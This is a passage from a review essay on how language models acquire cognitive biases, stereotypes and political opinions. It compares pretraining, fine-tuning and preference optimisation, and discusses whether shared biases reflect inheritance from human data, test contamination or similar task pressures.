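| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Hindsight bias | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |
| Status quo bias | −0.23 | 0.01 | −0.02 | 0.19 |

Scores for the framing effect, hindsight bias (seeing past events as more predictable than they were) and belief bias closely follow the base model. For belief bias, all six OLMo models had negative scores and all six T5 models had positive ones. Loss aversion scores follow the fine-tuning examples. All six models trained on Tulu-2 had positive scores, and none of those trained on Flan scored above 0.01. Status quo bias scores follow neither the base model nor the fine-tuning examples.

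The fine-tuning was also lighter than usual. To save computing power, the researchers used LoRA, which trains a set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged, and they cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. Their models recovered at least 85% of the original models' gains on a general knowledge test, but some biases differed greatly. The original Flan-T5 scored 0.86 for status quo bias and 0.50 for belief bias on valid arguments, while its imitations averaged 0.19 and 0.10. The large difference in framing is also much smaller in the original models, with OLMo at 0.35 and Flan-T5 at 0.44. Heavier fine-tuning might therefore have left less of the base model's pattern.

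The base models also hardly showed the biases that supposedly came from them. On the three scores that the paper reports for both, OLMo scored between 0.00 and 0.04 and T5 between −0.03 and 0.09. The researchers propose that pretraining leaves a latent bias, which fine-tuning brings to the surface, but their causal model assumes this latent bias and they did not measure it directly. The data fit a more modest explanation equally well, that pretraining affects how a model responds to fine-tuning without giving it the bias beforehand.

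Finally, the base models OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as in training data. T5 processes the prompt with one part of the network and generates the answer with another, while OLMo uses the same part for both. Any of these differences could produce the clusters, so the experiment cannot show that the pretraining text is responsible.

A smaller comparison answers some of these objections. The researchers also tested six models that other teams had built by fine-tuning all the weights of Llama 2 or Mistral, two base models with similar architectures. Grouping the models by base model again fitted better than grouping them by fine-tuning examples, with silhouette scores of 0.096 and 0.014. This agrees with the main experiment, but the comparison is too small to confirm it. Six models can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways, so even the best possible division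 would arise by chance one time in ten.

### Tracing stereotypes through pretraining

A better test of the pretraining text's effect would keep the network's design fixed and change the corpus. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses models that meet this condition. The study measures social stereotypes rather than cognitive biases such as anchoring or belief bias, so it can only suggest how cognitive biases arise.

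The tests use paired sentences, such as one calling Italians lazy and one calling them diligent. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the model assigns a higher probability to the stereotypical sentence, so 50% means no overall lean. Because the model only has to assign probabilities, the tests work on a base model that cannot yet answer questions.

The researchers examined more than 780 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. In OLMo 2 1B, the bias rose most sharply within the first 6.82% of pretraining, while the model was also acquiring general language ability. The bias then stayed fairly level through the rest of pretraining and through post-training.

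#### Word association in the corpus

The researchers suspected that models learn stereotypes as part of learning which words go together. They checked this with pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

PMI(u, v) = log [ p(u, v) / (p(u) × p(v)) ]

In an invented example, "Italy" appears in 1% of passages and "lazy" in 2%. If the words were unrelated, they would appear together in 0.02% of passages. If they instead appear together in 0.04%, the ratio of the actual rate to the expected rate is 2, and the PMI is log 2, or about 0.69. For each pair of sentences, the researchers subtracted the PMI of the non-stereotyped wording from the PMI of the stereotyped wording.

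At the start of training, this difference was unrelated to the models' preferences. From step 2,000 onward, the two were consistently and positively correlated in both OLMo 2 1B and Pythia 1B, after controlling for word frequency and sentence length. This is fairly direct evidence that the pretraining text is involved, since the models preferred the stereotypes that their own corpora contained.

#### Seeds and data recipes

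Ten Pythia models that differed only in their random seeds ended with similar overall scores, with a standard deviation of 1.21 percentage points on one benchmark and 0.84 on the other. Scores for particular stereotypes varied more, and those for physical appearance differed by up to 19.44 points between seeds.

The researchers also compared 25 models that had the same design but different mixtures of pretraining data. On one benchmark, a model trained on the Dolma corpus scored 60.97% and one trained on the DCLM corpus scored 61.92%. A model trained on a mixture with 75% DCLM scored higher than both, at 63.49%. Filtering for quality raised bias in one corpus and lowered it in another.

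The text may still matter even though the recipe has a small effect, because all these corpora are large collections of mostly ordinary text and may contain much the same stereotypes. But the effect is small, so a developer cannot easily predict how changing the sources will affect a bias. If the same is true of cognitive biases, two companies that collect different web data might still end up with models that have similar biases.

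#### What post-training left in place

In another experiment, the researchers scrambled the word for the social group inside a model, which weakened its preference for the stereotype. Copying in activations from the base model restored the preference in the post-trained model about as well as copying in the post-trained model's own activations, and activations from the post-trained model worked similarly well in the base model. Post-training had evidently kept the internal representation that the stereotype depended on.

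The strength of the preference changed modestly. Stereotypes about professions became 14.1% stronger in OLMo 2 and 8.9% weaker in Llama 3.2. These figures reflect which sentence a model assigns a higher probability. A chatbot could keep the association and still decline to call Italians lazy when a user asks, so the test probably understates how much post-training changes conversations.

### Example answers and opinions

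The evidence that fine-tuning matters is stronger for opinions. Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families on either the WildChat or the Alpaca dataset. At regular intervals during training, they asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether to stop immigration. GPT-4o classified the written answers as supportive, neutral or opposed, and its labels matched a manual check in 92 of 100 cases.

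The example answers changed the models' stances quickly. On immigration, training on WildChat raised the neutral share of Llama 3 3B's answers by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca raised the supportive share by 15 points and left the neutral share almost unchanged. These changes matched the stances in the examples, since about 72% of the relevant answers in WildChat were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive.

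Neither dataset was meant to teach opinions. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that the neutral answers come from GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides. If so, OpenAI's decision about how its chatbot should behave affected models that other people trained later. Those models would then resemble a developer's policy, and only indirectly anyone's political views.

This experiment is designed almost like the cross-tuning experiment, with two model families and two sets of examples, but it had the opposite result. Llama and Qwen models moved in the same direction when trained on the same examples, and models from the same family moved apart when the examples differed. The method may partly explain the difference, since Bhatia and colleagues trained all the weights.

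#### What raters add

In the same study, the researchers then applied three preference optimization methods, using two common sets of ratings. They report little or no further change in stance, which is fair for some topics but too strong for others. On climate change, for example, one method raised the supportive share by 27 points, more than Alpaca had raised it on immigration.

The changes were usually small because, in both sets of ratings, the preferred and rejected answers mostly took the same position and differed in tone, length or style. When a rater chooses between two neutral answers about immigration, the choice gives the model no information about which position to take.

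To test this explanation, the researchers had a model write one supportive and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. They marked the supportive answers as better in one version of the data and the opposing answers as better in another. When the supportive answers were marked as better, direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to make the preferred answer more probable than the rejected one, raised support on immigration by 53 points. SimPO, a simpler related method, raised it by 15 points, and PPO, a form of reinforcement learning that penalizes movement away from the starting model, left it unchanged. When the opposing answers were marked as better, DPO shifted the model only partway towards opposition, which it had seldom expressed before. Raters can therefore change a model's opinions, but only if they choose between answers with different opinions and the training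 method allows the model's opinions to shift.

What a model learns from raters also depends on the base model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied reward models, which learn from ratings to score answers and then guide reinforcement learning. One developer had trained two of them on the same ratings, one starting from Google's Gemma and the other from Meta's Llama. For one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Gemma version scored forms of "Love" highest, while the Llama version favored forms of "Freedom".

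Across ten public reward models, those based on Gemma ranked words about relationships higher, while those based on Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher. The underlying pretrained models already differed in the same way. Christian and colleagues also trained their own reward models with identical data and settings, and the difference persisted. So training on raters' preferences does not simply replace what a model learned in pretraining. Still, the comparison covers two companies' base models and does not show which part of pretraining made one of them favour freedom.

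#### Opinions in the base model

Bhatia and colleagues found that example answers matter more than later ratings. They deliberately left pretraining out of their study, so they did not test whether example answers also matter more than the pretraining text.

*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) gives some evidence for an earlier origin. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in all the training datasets it examined. Across policy issues, the stances in the data correlated with the models' stances at 0.88 on average. The base version of OLMo 3 already leaned the same way as the later versions. However, the pretraining and post-training data also leaned the same way as each other, so the correlation cannot separate their effects. Only one model family had the complete data needed to compare the stages.

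### Mixing two groups' opinions

*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* describes a more controlled experiment, in which the researchers knew exactly whose opinions the training data contained. They took questions from the American polls that Santurkar and colleagues had used, and compared two groups at a time: Democrats and Republicans, more and less educated people, or evangelical Protestants and everyone else. They kept only the questions on which the two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale.

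For each comparison they built 11 sets of training examples. The share of answers from group 1 rose from 0% to 100% across the sets, in steps of 10%, and the rest came from group 2. Only half the questions appeared in training, each in 25 reworded versions.

The researchers trained three base models on these sets. Before this training, the models picked the first listed option on at least 94.9% of the questions, so the method could not detect any opinions in them. The experiment therefore shows how post-training creates a preference, but not how it changes one formed in pretraining.

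#### Agreement and amplification

Let p be the proportion of training answers from group 1. After training, let n₁ be the number of questions on which the model gives group 1's most common answer, and n₂ the number on which it gives group 2's. The agreement score is

Agr(p) = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

A score of 0.5 means that the model sides with both groups equally often. The amplification score measures how far the model goes beyond the imbalance in its training data:

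Amp(p) = Agr(p) − p, if p is above 0.5
Amp(p) = p − Agr(p), if p is below 0.5

In a made-up example, 70% of the training answers are Democratic. On 100 questions, the model gives the Democratic answer 80 times, the Republican answer 16 times and some other answer 4 times. The agreement score leaves out the 4 other answers, so it is 80/96, or about 0.83. The amplification score is 0.83 − 0.70 = 0.13, which means the model is more one-sided than its training data.

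The table gives average amplification in percentage points for five training sequences, calculated from the paper's results for the three models and three comparisons. The largest possible average is 25. Only the last step in each sequence used an unbalanced mixture. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to the same question and learns from the ones that earn more reward.

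| Training sequence | Questions seen in reworded form | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | +15.4 | −5.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, DPO | +16.5 | −6.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, GRPO | +8.9 | −7.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, DPO, GRPO | +4.4 | −10.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, GRPO, DPO | +12.9 | −8.8 |

On reworded versions of training questions, nearly every combination of model, topic and method amplified the majority opinion. Method made more difference than model or topic. Training sequences that ended in GRPO amplified the majority opinion least, possibly because GRPO relies on differences in reward between a model's answers, which are few once the model gives the same answer every time.

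On new questions, the models moved towards the group that dominated the training data, but by less than that group's share of the data would suggest. A model trained on Democratic answers to some questions also gave more Democratic answers to others, so it had learned something more general than the specific answers it was trained on.

Some of the amplification comes from the scoring, which counts only the model's most probable answer. A model that gave the Democratic answer a 70% probability on every question would have an agreement score of 1, because that answer would always be its most probable. When the researchers compared full sets of probabilities instead, amplification was lower for all five sequences but remained positive.

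Written reasoning had a larger effect. When models learned to reason before answering, their agreement scores stayed close to the proportions in the data. They still acquired the majority's preference but no longer exaggerated it much.

*From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) reports a related effect in ordinary post-trained models. When base models and their post-trained versions estimated people's views, the post-trained versions' estimates were much more uniform but further from the human answers on average. The paper calls this soft evidence because it compares finished models and does not vary the training, but the result suggests that post-training causes some of the uniformity in models' survey answers.

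#### Removing a preference and passing it on

The researchers also tried to remove a preference by training further on a different mixture of Democratic and Republican examples. A second round of supervised fine-tuning always worked, and the mixture it needed was close to balanced. DPO kept more of the original preference, so a strongly Democratic model needed mostly Republican examples to become neutral. When DPO and then GRPO followed the initial fine-tuning, 4 of 11 versions of Llama 3.1 8B did not become neutral with any mixture. Preferences learned from early example answers can therefore persist through later training on ratings, as Bhatia and colleagues also found.

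An opinion can even spread without any text that expresses it. Developers often train a small "student" model on the answers of a larger "teacher", a process called distillation. In one experiment, teachers with opposite preferences answered 5,000 questions from each of three ordinary tests, of common sense, general knowledge and school mathematics. In every combination tested, students trained on the two teachers' answers differed in the same direction as the teachers, even when the students were trained only on mathematics solutions.

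The paper does not explain how the answers carry the preference. The teachers had also learned their preferences from survey answers alone, so an ordinary model might pass on less. But the finding makes it harder to trace a model's opinion back to people. A student model could side with evangelical Protestants even if no evangelicals, or anyone writing about religion, contributed to its fine-tuning data.

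### Why biases and opinions may have different origins

The evidence suggests that pretraining contributes more to cognitive biases and stereotypes, while example answers contribute more to opinions. A plausible reason is that a single answer can express an opinion. An example that supports immigration shows the model exactly what to say, and a few thousand such examples can set a pattern.

Most cognitive biases are visible only when two answers are compared. An allocation of 60% reveals anchoring only if we know that the same manager would have chosen 40% without the anchor. A set of example answers rarely contains both versions of a problem, so it doesn't directly teach or correct the bias. The model's bias may instead depend on how the network already represents numbers, wording or plausibility. Bertolazzi and colleagues found one such representation, in which the directions for validity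 and plausibility overlap. Pretraining is the stage most likely to have produced it, although they did not trace its origin.

This explanation also fits some exceptions. Cheung and colleagues' experiments suggested that omission bias and the habit of answering "no" come from fine-tuning models as chatbots. Both can appear in a single example answer. An answer that declines or advises against acting teaches caution in the same way that another teaches support for immigration. Loss aversion, which varied with the example answers in the cross-tuning experiment, could have a similar origin if the conversations in Tulu-2 contain more cautious advice than the tasks in Flan. Nobody has checked this, but both datasets are public, so a researcher could count the cautious answers in each, remove them and repeat the fine-tuning.

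## Whether shared biases show inheritance from human data

Knowing which stage of training produces a bias does not explain why the bias resembles a human one. The usual explanation is inheritance, and the argument for it has three steps:

1. Language models and people show the same bias.
2. The models learned from data that people made.
3. The best explanation of the shared bias is that the models took it from those data.

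The third step is the weakest, because several other processes could give a model a human-like bias. The first two steps also establish less than they seem to.

### What the premises establish

The first premise is true only of some biases in some models. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) tested 14 models on syllogisms where logic and belief agree and on syllogisms where they conflict. Accuracy on the two kinds differed by less than 2 percentage points for the best models and by as much as 46.9 points for weaker ones. All 14 models learned from human text, so training on human text does not guarantee that the finished model has the bias. Some models also lack or reverse human biases when making decisions, which supports the same conclusion. A defender of inheritance could reply that the best models acquired the bias and later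 learned to overcome it, but would then need separate evidence that they once had it.

The second premise is true, but data made by people do not necessarily carry people's biases. Authors and editors correct many mistakes before they publish. Some biases, such as anchoring, also leave little trace in writing because they cannot be detected from a single answer. A model has inherited a bias only if the data contain a pattern that amounts to the bias and the model acquired the bias from that pattern.

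### Five explanations

The table sets inheritance in this strict sense, as copied errors, beside four rivals.

| Explanation | Where the bias comes from | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Copied errors | Mistakes in people's writing | The bias disappears if the training text contains no such mistakes |
| Interfering knowledge | True information about the world | The bias remains without the mistakes, but disappears when a problem has no familiar content |
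| Test contamination | Famous test items, their answers and reports of the results | The bias is strong on famous tests and weak on new ones |
| Similar pressures | The demands of a task and the limits of the system that performs it | The bias also appears in systems that never learned from human text |
| Test artefacts | The format or scoring of the test | The bias changes with the order of the options, their labels or the scoring |

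Several of these could contribute to the same bias. Test contamination is close to inheritance, since the model learns the bias from human data. But it learns from descriptions of biased people, and the people who wrote those descriptions may have reasoned well themselves.

Artefacts can arise even before training. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) tested small, untrained networks with the designs of GPT-2 and Llama 2 on 2,000 random sequences. The networks predicted the same token far more often than expected by chance. If that token were an option label, this could contribute to trained models' bias towards option A, but training changes a network's preferences.

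### A corpus written by perfect logicians

A model's knowledge of the world could interfere with its reasoning even if its training data contained no reasoning errors to copy. If perfect logicians wrote the whole corpus about the ordinary world, they would usually start from true premises. Their valid arguments would therefore nearly always have believable conclusions, and a model could learn to use believability as a clue to validity.

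Whether this leads to belief bias depends on how well the model can check an argument's logic. In an invented example, half the arguments in the corpus are valid, and the other half are invalid ones that the logicians quote as mistakes to avoid. The conclusion is true in 95% of the valid arguments and 50% of the invalid ones. The model judges an argument's form correctly 80% of the time.

If the check indicates that an argument is valid and the conclusion is true, the probability that the argument really is valid is

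0.8 × 0.95 / (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5) ≈ 0.88

If the check indicates the same but the conclusion is false, the probability is only

0.8 × 0.05 / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.5) ≈ 0.29

A model that followed these probabilities would reject every argument with a false conclusion, so it would misjudge all the valid ones and correctly judge all the invalid ones. When the conclusion was true, it would correctly judge 80% of both valid and invalid arguments. By the formula of Bertolazzi and colleagues, its content effect would be ½ × (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.5.

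This model would have a strong belief bias even though nobody who wrote its training text had ever made the error. The bias would be larger on valid arguments than on invalid ones, as it was in nine of the ten models Bertolazzi and colleagues tested, but not in people. It would disappear as the model got better at logic. If the model's check were right 99% of the time, an argument with a false conclusion that passed the check would still have a 91% chance of being valid, so the model would accept it.

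The result also depends on the logicians' choice of examples. If they wrote many exercises with premises like "all birds are fish", believability would no longer be a clue to validity, and using it would not help a model. Researchers could test this by training small models on two error-free corpora that contain the same facts, one with such exercises and one without. If models copy belief bias from human errors, neither model should show it. If knowledge interferes with logic, at least the model trained without the exercises should show it.

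*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes a more general version of this process. In its mathematical framework, the frequencies in a training corpus act as a prior, meaning the probabilities a model assigns before taking the prompt into account. The model may produce a combination that was common in the corpus even when the prompt supports a rarer one. The common combination need not be a mistake in the original text to be the wrong answer to the prompt.

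Problems with nonsense words, like those Lampinen and colleagues used, are less useful for this comparison because they remove both the model's knowledge of the subject and any human mistakes about it that the model could have copied. If the bias disappears, either explanation could be right.

### Human-like biases without human errors

Some researchers have trained systems on data that contain no human mistakes. *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice* (Zhu, Yan and Griffiths, 2024) describes Arithmetic-GPT, a model with about 10 million parameters trained only on a million computer-generated equations, such as 30 × 0.79 − 261 × 0.83 = −192.93. Calculating the expected value of a gamble requires the same arithmetic, since each amount is multiplied by its probability and the results are added. In one version of the data, probabilities and amounts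 appeared as often as they do in everyday life, as estimated partly from payments from UK bank accounts. In another, all values were equally common.

The researchers then gave the trained model gambles that people had faced in earlier experiments and used its internal activations to predict how often people had chosen each gamble. The table shows how much of the variation in people's choices each method explained in the larger of two risky-choice datasets.

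| Basis of the prediction | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic-GPT before training | 21.0% |
| Difference in expected value | 31.6% |
| Prospect theory | 51.5% |
| Llama 3 70B, activations for problems in words | 66.2% |
| Arithmetic-GPT, all values equally common | 69.3% |
| Arithmetic-GPT, everyday values | 70.8% |
| Network trained directly on people's choices | 82.7% |

With everyday values, the activations also had some of the distortions that prospect theory describes. In them, losses counted 1.4 times as much as equal gains, compared with about 2.25 times in a classic estimate for people. The versions trained on other data had fewer of these distortions.

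However, Arithmetic-GPT did not choose any gambles itself. The researchers fitted a regression to people's choices, so human data entered the analysis after training. The everyday values also come from human life, although they are not errors. The regression could draw on three lists of 320 numbers for each problem, whereas prospect theory has only a few adjustable parameters. This flexibility does not explain the whole result, since the same method worked poorly on the untrained network. The experiment shows that training on correct sums can produce human-like distortions inside a model, but it does not show that such a model would make biased decisions.

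*In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters* (2024) tested language models that repeatedly chose between two options and saw the outcomes. The models learned more from better-than-expected outcomes than from worse-than-expected ones, which psychologists call an optimism bias. The researchers also used reinforcement learning to train agents specifically for this kind of task. These agents developed the same bias, which reversed when they learned about the option they had not chosen and disappeared when they had no control over the choice. Earlier work had suggested that this way of learning can earn the most reward. If so, people and machines could arrive at it independently.

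Memory for lists is the clearest case of similar pressures. Salvatore and colleagues trained networks only on randomly chosen nouns or symbols and the correct answers, so there were no human memory errors to copy. Yet GPT-2 and Llama models trained to recall a whole list started from the beginning, as people tend to, and so did a recurrent network, an older design that also processes a list in order. The same task did not produce this pattern in T5, which can process a list in both directions at once and started from any position about equally often. Some networks give unusually strong attention to the first few words, and when the researchers disrupted that attention, the advantage of those words disappeared.

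All three studies used small or specialized systems. They show that a system can develop a human-like bias without learning from human errors, but a large language model could still have acquired the same bias by copying those errors.

### Biases that children have

Adults wrote most of the text models learn from, so a bias found mainly in children is a useful test of inheritance. In *Do Language Models Exhibit the Same Cognitive Biases in Problem Solving*, Opedal, Stolfo and colleagues (2024) tested three effects known from research on how children solve arithmetic word problems. They generated new problems so that the models were unlikely to have seen them, and compared 500 matched pairs for each effect.

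The first effect is that wording changes how hard a problem is for children. "Alice has 5 apples. Bob has 3 fewer apples than Alice" is easier for them than "Alice has 5 apples. Alice has 3 more apples than Bob." Both lead to 5 − 3, but "more" suggests addition. The second is that children find it easier to work out how many apples Alice has left after giving some away than to compare how many apples two people have. The third, the carry effect, is that arithmetic is harder when it requires carrying or borrowing, as in 22 − 3. The table gives the accuracy of three of the models when they wrote out their reasoning.

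| | Wording fits the operation | Wording conflicts | Giving away | Comparison | No carry | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 61.8% | 33.6% | 83.4% | 52.0% | 78.6% | 75.6% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 82.8% | 61.4% | 99.0% | 76.2% | 97.0% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.4% | 72.4% | 99.2% | 91.4% | 99.6% | 99.6% |

The effect of wording was statistically significant in 20 of 23 combinations of model and prompt, and nearly all the models did better on problems in which somebody gave something away. The carry effect was significant in only one combination. GPT-4 Turbo made too few mistakes to show a carry effect, but smaller models made many and still showed no consistent difference.

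Opedal and colleagues think the training data are the most plausible explanation. They did not have access to those data, so they examined three public collections of word problems that the models had probably seen. Among the relevant problems, the wording fitted the operation in 15 and conflicted with it in 3. They also estimated that 260 problems involved transfers, such as giving things away, and counted 18 that involved comparisons. These numbers are small, but the types of problem that models found easier were more common.

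A model may get a problem with unusual wording wrong only because it has seen few like it, even if the training text solves such problems correctly. Human bias could still be an indirect cause, since writers may avoid wording that they find awkward. The model would then inherit a consequence of the bias, an uneven supply of examples, without seeing anyone make the mistake.

The missing carry effect does not show which explanation is right. Psychologists attribute the carry effect in people partly to the limits of working memory. A model might lack the effect because published sums are mostly correct whether or not they involve a carry, or because its network does not have the same limits. The result is evidence against the idea that a model that shares some of children's difficulties must solve problems as they do. Opedal and colleagues note that the two shared effects could also arise because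 models and children use similar algorithms, but they consider this less plausible.

### Famous tests in the training text

A model can learn both the questions and the expected results of psychology's best-known experiments from its training text. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) tested 21 models on four widely used psychological questionnaires. The models could recall items and scoring rules, and could adjust their answers to reach a target score. *GenPT* (2026) found strong evidence that image-processing models had been trained on the pictures from classic projective tests, in which people interpret ambiguous images.

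A model can know a test without using that knowledge to answer it, so researchers compare famous versions of tests with new ones. *R.U.Psycho?* (2025) did this with the trolley problem, the dilemma about diverting a runaway trolley towards one person to save several others. Aya-23, an open model, approved of the diversion in 2.8% of its answers to the classic wording and 100% of its answers to an equivalent story set in the sky. This difference could result from contamination, but rewording often changes models' answers even to questions that are not famous.

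*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) separated the effect of a task's wording from the effect of knowing that the task is an experiment. Some prompts named the effect under study, and others presented an ordinary task. Each task also had a textbook version and a version with invented content. The table gives the results for gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, with no assigned personality. An anchoring score of 0 means that the anchor had no effect, and a score of 1 means that the model repeated the anchor. The other scores are differences between two shares of answers.

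| | Not named, textbook | Not named, invented | Named, textbook | Named, invented | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.79 | about 0.50 |
| Anchoring | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 1.01 | about 0.49 |
| Sunk cost (continuing because of past spending) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | about 0.35 |

The framing result is evidence that a model can produce an effect because it has learned what psychologists expect. Simple recall of a famous answer does not explain the result, since the textbook version had almost no effect when the prompt did not name the experiment, and the invented version had the larger effect when the prompt named it. The model may have learned a general rule that people in framing experiments change their choices. However, the model nearly always chose the safe option when the prompt did not name the experiment, which left little room for a framing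 effect to appear. Each version also used only one scenario.

Anchoring showed the opposite pattern. Naming the experiment made little difference, but knowledge of the subject eliminated the effect. When the quantity was invented, the anchor was the only number the model had, so using it may have been sensible. Bose points out that people also anchor on subjects they partly know about, and that the experiment didn't test the model on any. The sunk cost results are hard to reconcile with a general tendency to absorb human biases, because books and articles often describe this one. However, the prompts stated that the project had poor prospects and that abandoning it was more cost-effective, which made the right choice fairly obvious.

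A test of conformity gives a clearer sign of recall. In Solomon Asch's experiment, other people give an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line, and many participants go along with them. Llama 3.3 70B conformed in 46.2% of trials when the prompt named the experiment and described the model as agreeable. When Bose replaced the lines with strings of symbols, the rate fell to 3.8%. The model never conformed when the prompt neither named the experiment nor described it as agreeable.

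#### Reports of a bias as a source of the bias

A model can also pick up a bias from a text that warns against it. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) gave GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 72B the abstract of one of three papers on loss aversion, then offered them gambles. The papers had estimated that people give losses 1.96, 1.31 or 1.07 times as much weight as equal gains. The models were more loss-averse when the paper they had read reported a stronger effect, even when it described the effect as a bias.

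The prompt told the models to answer using only the information provided, so they may have treated the paper as an instruction. Another experiment, which avoided this problem, described two currencies of equal value and reported, for example, that people preferred 12 units of the first to 11 of the second. Anyone would choose the larger amount, so this choice reveals no preference between the currencies. Both models still tended to favour the currency that people had chosen. These experiments tested the effect of text in a prompt, but the same text might have less influence as a tiny part of a training corpus.

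### A corpus with no psychology

The second thought experiment removes every text about psychology from an ordinary corpus. Textbooks, research papers and popular articles about cognitive bias would go, but arguments, advice, stories and everyday mistakes would remain.

If a bias comes from contamination, it should disappear or become much weaker in this experiment. Naming a framing experiment in the prompt would have no special effect on the model, so Bose's large framing effects should shrink. Under the other four explanations, biases should change little, because the proposed sources of bias would remain. The experiment could therefore show which biases depend on contamination, but not where the rest come from.

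Some biases might even be stronger in a model trained without psychology texts, because these texts often explain the correct answer as well as the common mistake. Writers who discuss the bat-and-ball problem usually add that the ball costs 5 cents, and a model that never saw such texts might answer 10 cents more often. Contamination can thus hide a bias as well as create one, and a good score on a famous problem is weak evidence that a model reasons without the bias.

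Researchers already use a similar method to study grammar. *Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences* (2026) describes filtered-corpus training, which removes a particular construction from the training text and tests whether a model can still learn the rule from indirect evidence. Psychology would be harder to filter out than a grammatical construction, since investing advice discusses loss aversion and a novel can describe somebody who stays in a failing business because of the money already spent on it. A filter that removed all such text would also remove many ordinary examples of biased behaviour, and the experiment could no longer separate contamination from copied errors.

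### Training directly on human choices

The most direct way to test whether human data can make a model behave more like people is to train it on records of their behaviour. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) collected 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 participants in 160 psychological experiments. They wrote out each experiment as text and created a model called Centaur by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 70B to predict what the participants chose.

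The main measure was the average negative log-likelihood, which is lower when a model assigns a higher probability to what a person did. On participants left out of training, it was 0.58 for Llama, an average of 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for the individual experiments, and 0.44 for Centaur. A score of x corresponds to a probability of e^(−x), so these scores correspond to about 56%, 57% and 64%.

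Centaur also improved on tasks outside its training data. On a familiar learning task with a new story about magic carpets, the measure fell from 0.63 to 0.51. On logical reasoning, which Binz and colleagues had excluded from the training data, it fell from 1.92 to 1.65. The earlier preprint, *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024), reports that the model's scores on a separate set of behavioural measures also moved closer to people's.

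Centaur shows that a language model can learn regularities from human choices and apply them to new people and tasks. Inheritance is therefore possible, but every example in this training was a decision by a real participant, which is very different from training on web pages. Before fine-tuning, Llama predicted people's choices slightly less well on average than specialized psychological models did. If ordinary text had already taught Llama all of people's habits of choice, fine-tuning should have improved its predictions less. Some of the improvement may come from learning the format of the experiments or how variable people's choices are, neither of which is a bias.

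#### What Centaur may have learned instead

In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) tested whether Centaur needed to understand the experiments, using four tasks that it predicted especially well. In one condition they removed the instructions, and in another they replaced them with an instruction to always choose the letter J. Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialized models on all four tasks. When Liu and Ding left only the sequence of earlier choices, Centaur outperformed the specialized models on two of the four.

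They conclude that Centaur relied on superficial statistical cues, such as whether people tend to repeat a choice or switch. This is a serious objection to the claim that Centaur simulates human thought, but a weaker objection to the claim of inheritance from human data, since a tendency to repeat choices is also a regularity in human behaviour. Centaur also did significantly better with the full original prompt, so it was using more than the sequence of choices.

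Other critics looked for human limitations that Centaur lacks. According to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, Bowers and colleagues found that its short-term memory and reaction times were very different from people's. O'Grady (2025) reports in a news article that it could recall far too many digits for a human. The training data included a digit-span task, in which people try to remember a series of digits, so even training directly on data from people with limited memories did not reliably give the model the same limit.

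*Centaur: A model without a theory* adds that predicting behaviour successfully does not explain it. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) similarly describes Centaur as a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition. However, a model could inherit a bias from human choices and still produce it by an entirely different process.

### Why cultural skew is different

The argument for inheritance is stronger for opinions, because people often state them in writing. Two of the rival explanations are also weak here. No fact about the world makes one answer to "How important is religion in your life?" correct, and it is hard to think of a task whose demands would make a system answer like a Swede rather than an Ethiopian.

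A skew can also arise because some populations wrote more of the text than others, even if the data contain no mistakes and no individual author is biased. Suppose 80% of the relevant documents come from country A, where 70% of people agree with a statement, and 20% come from country B, where 30% agree. If the documents reflect opinion in each country, 62% of them agree (0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30%). A model that reproduced this share would be 8 percentage points below the level of agreement in A and 32 above the level in B.

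Controlled training experiments support the view that models inherit biases from human data. *Generative Language Models Exhibit Social Identity Biases* (2023) fine-tuned language models on posts by partisan US Twitter users, and the models took on the biases in those posts. Models can also pick up an opinion from text that does not state it. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) trained ten models on reactions that reflected a particular belief, and they became more likely to choose that belief in later tests. In a statistical comparison, the specific belief influenced their choices about twice as much as the general positive or negative tone did. A population's writing could therefore pass on its outlook through complaints and expressions of pleasure as well as arguments.

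Later training can weaken a skew without removing it. Christian and colleagues found that the difference between reward models based on Gemma and on Llama shrank as they added more ratings, but the choice of base model could still have a substantial effect even with very large amounts of data. They measured only two kinds of value, and other differences might need either more data or less to overcome.

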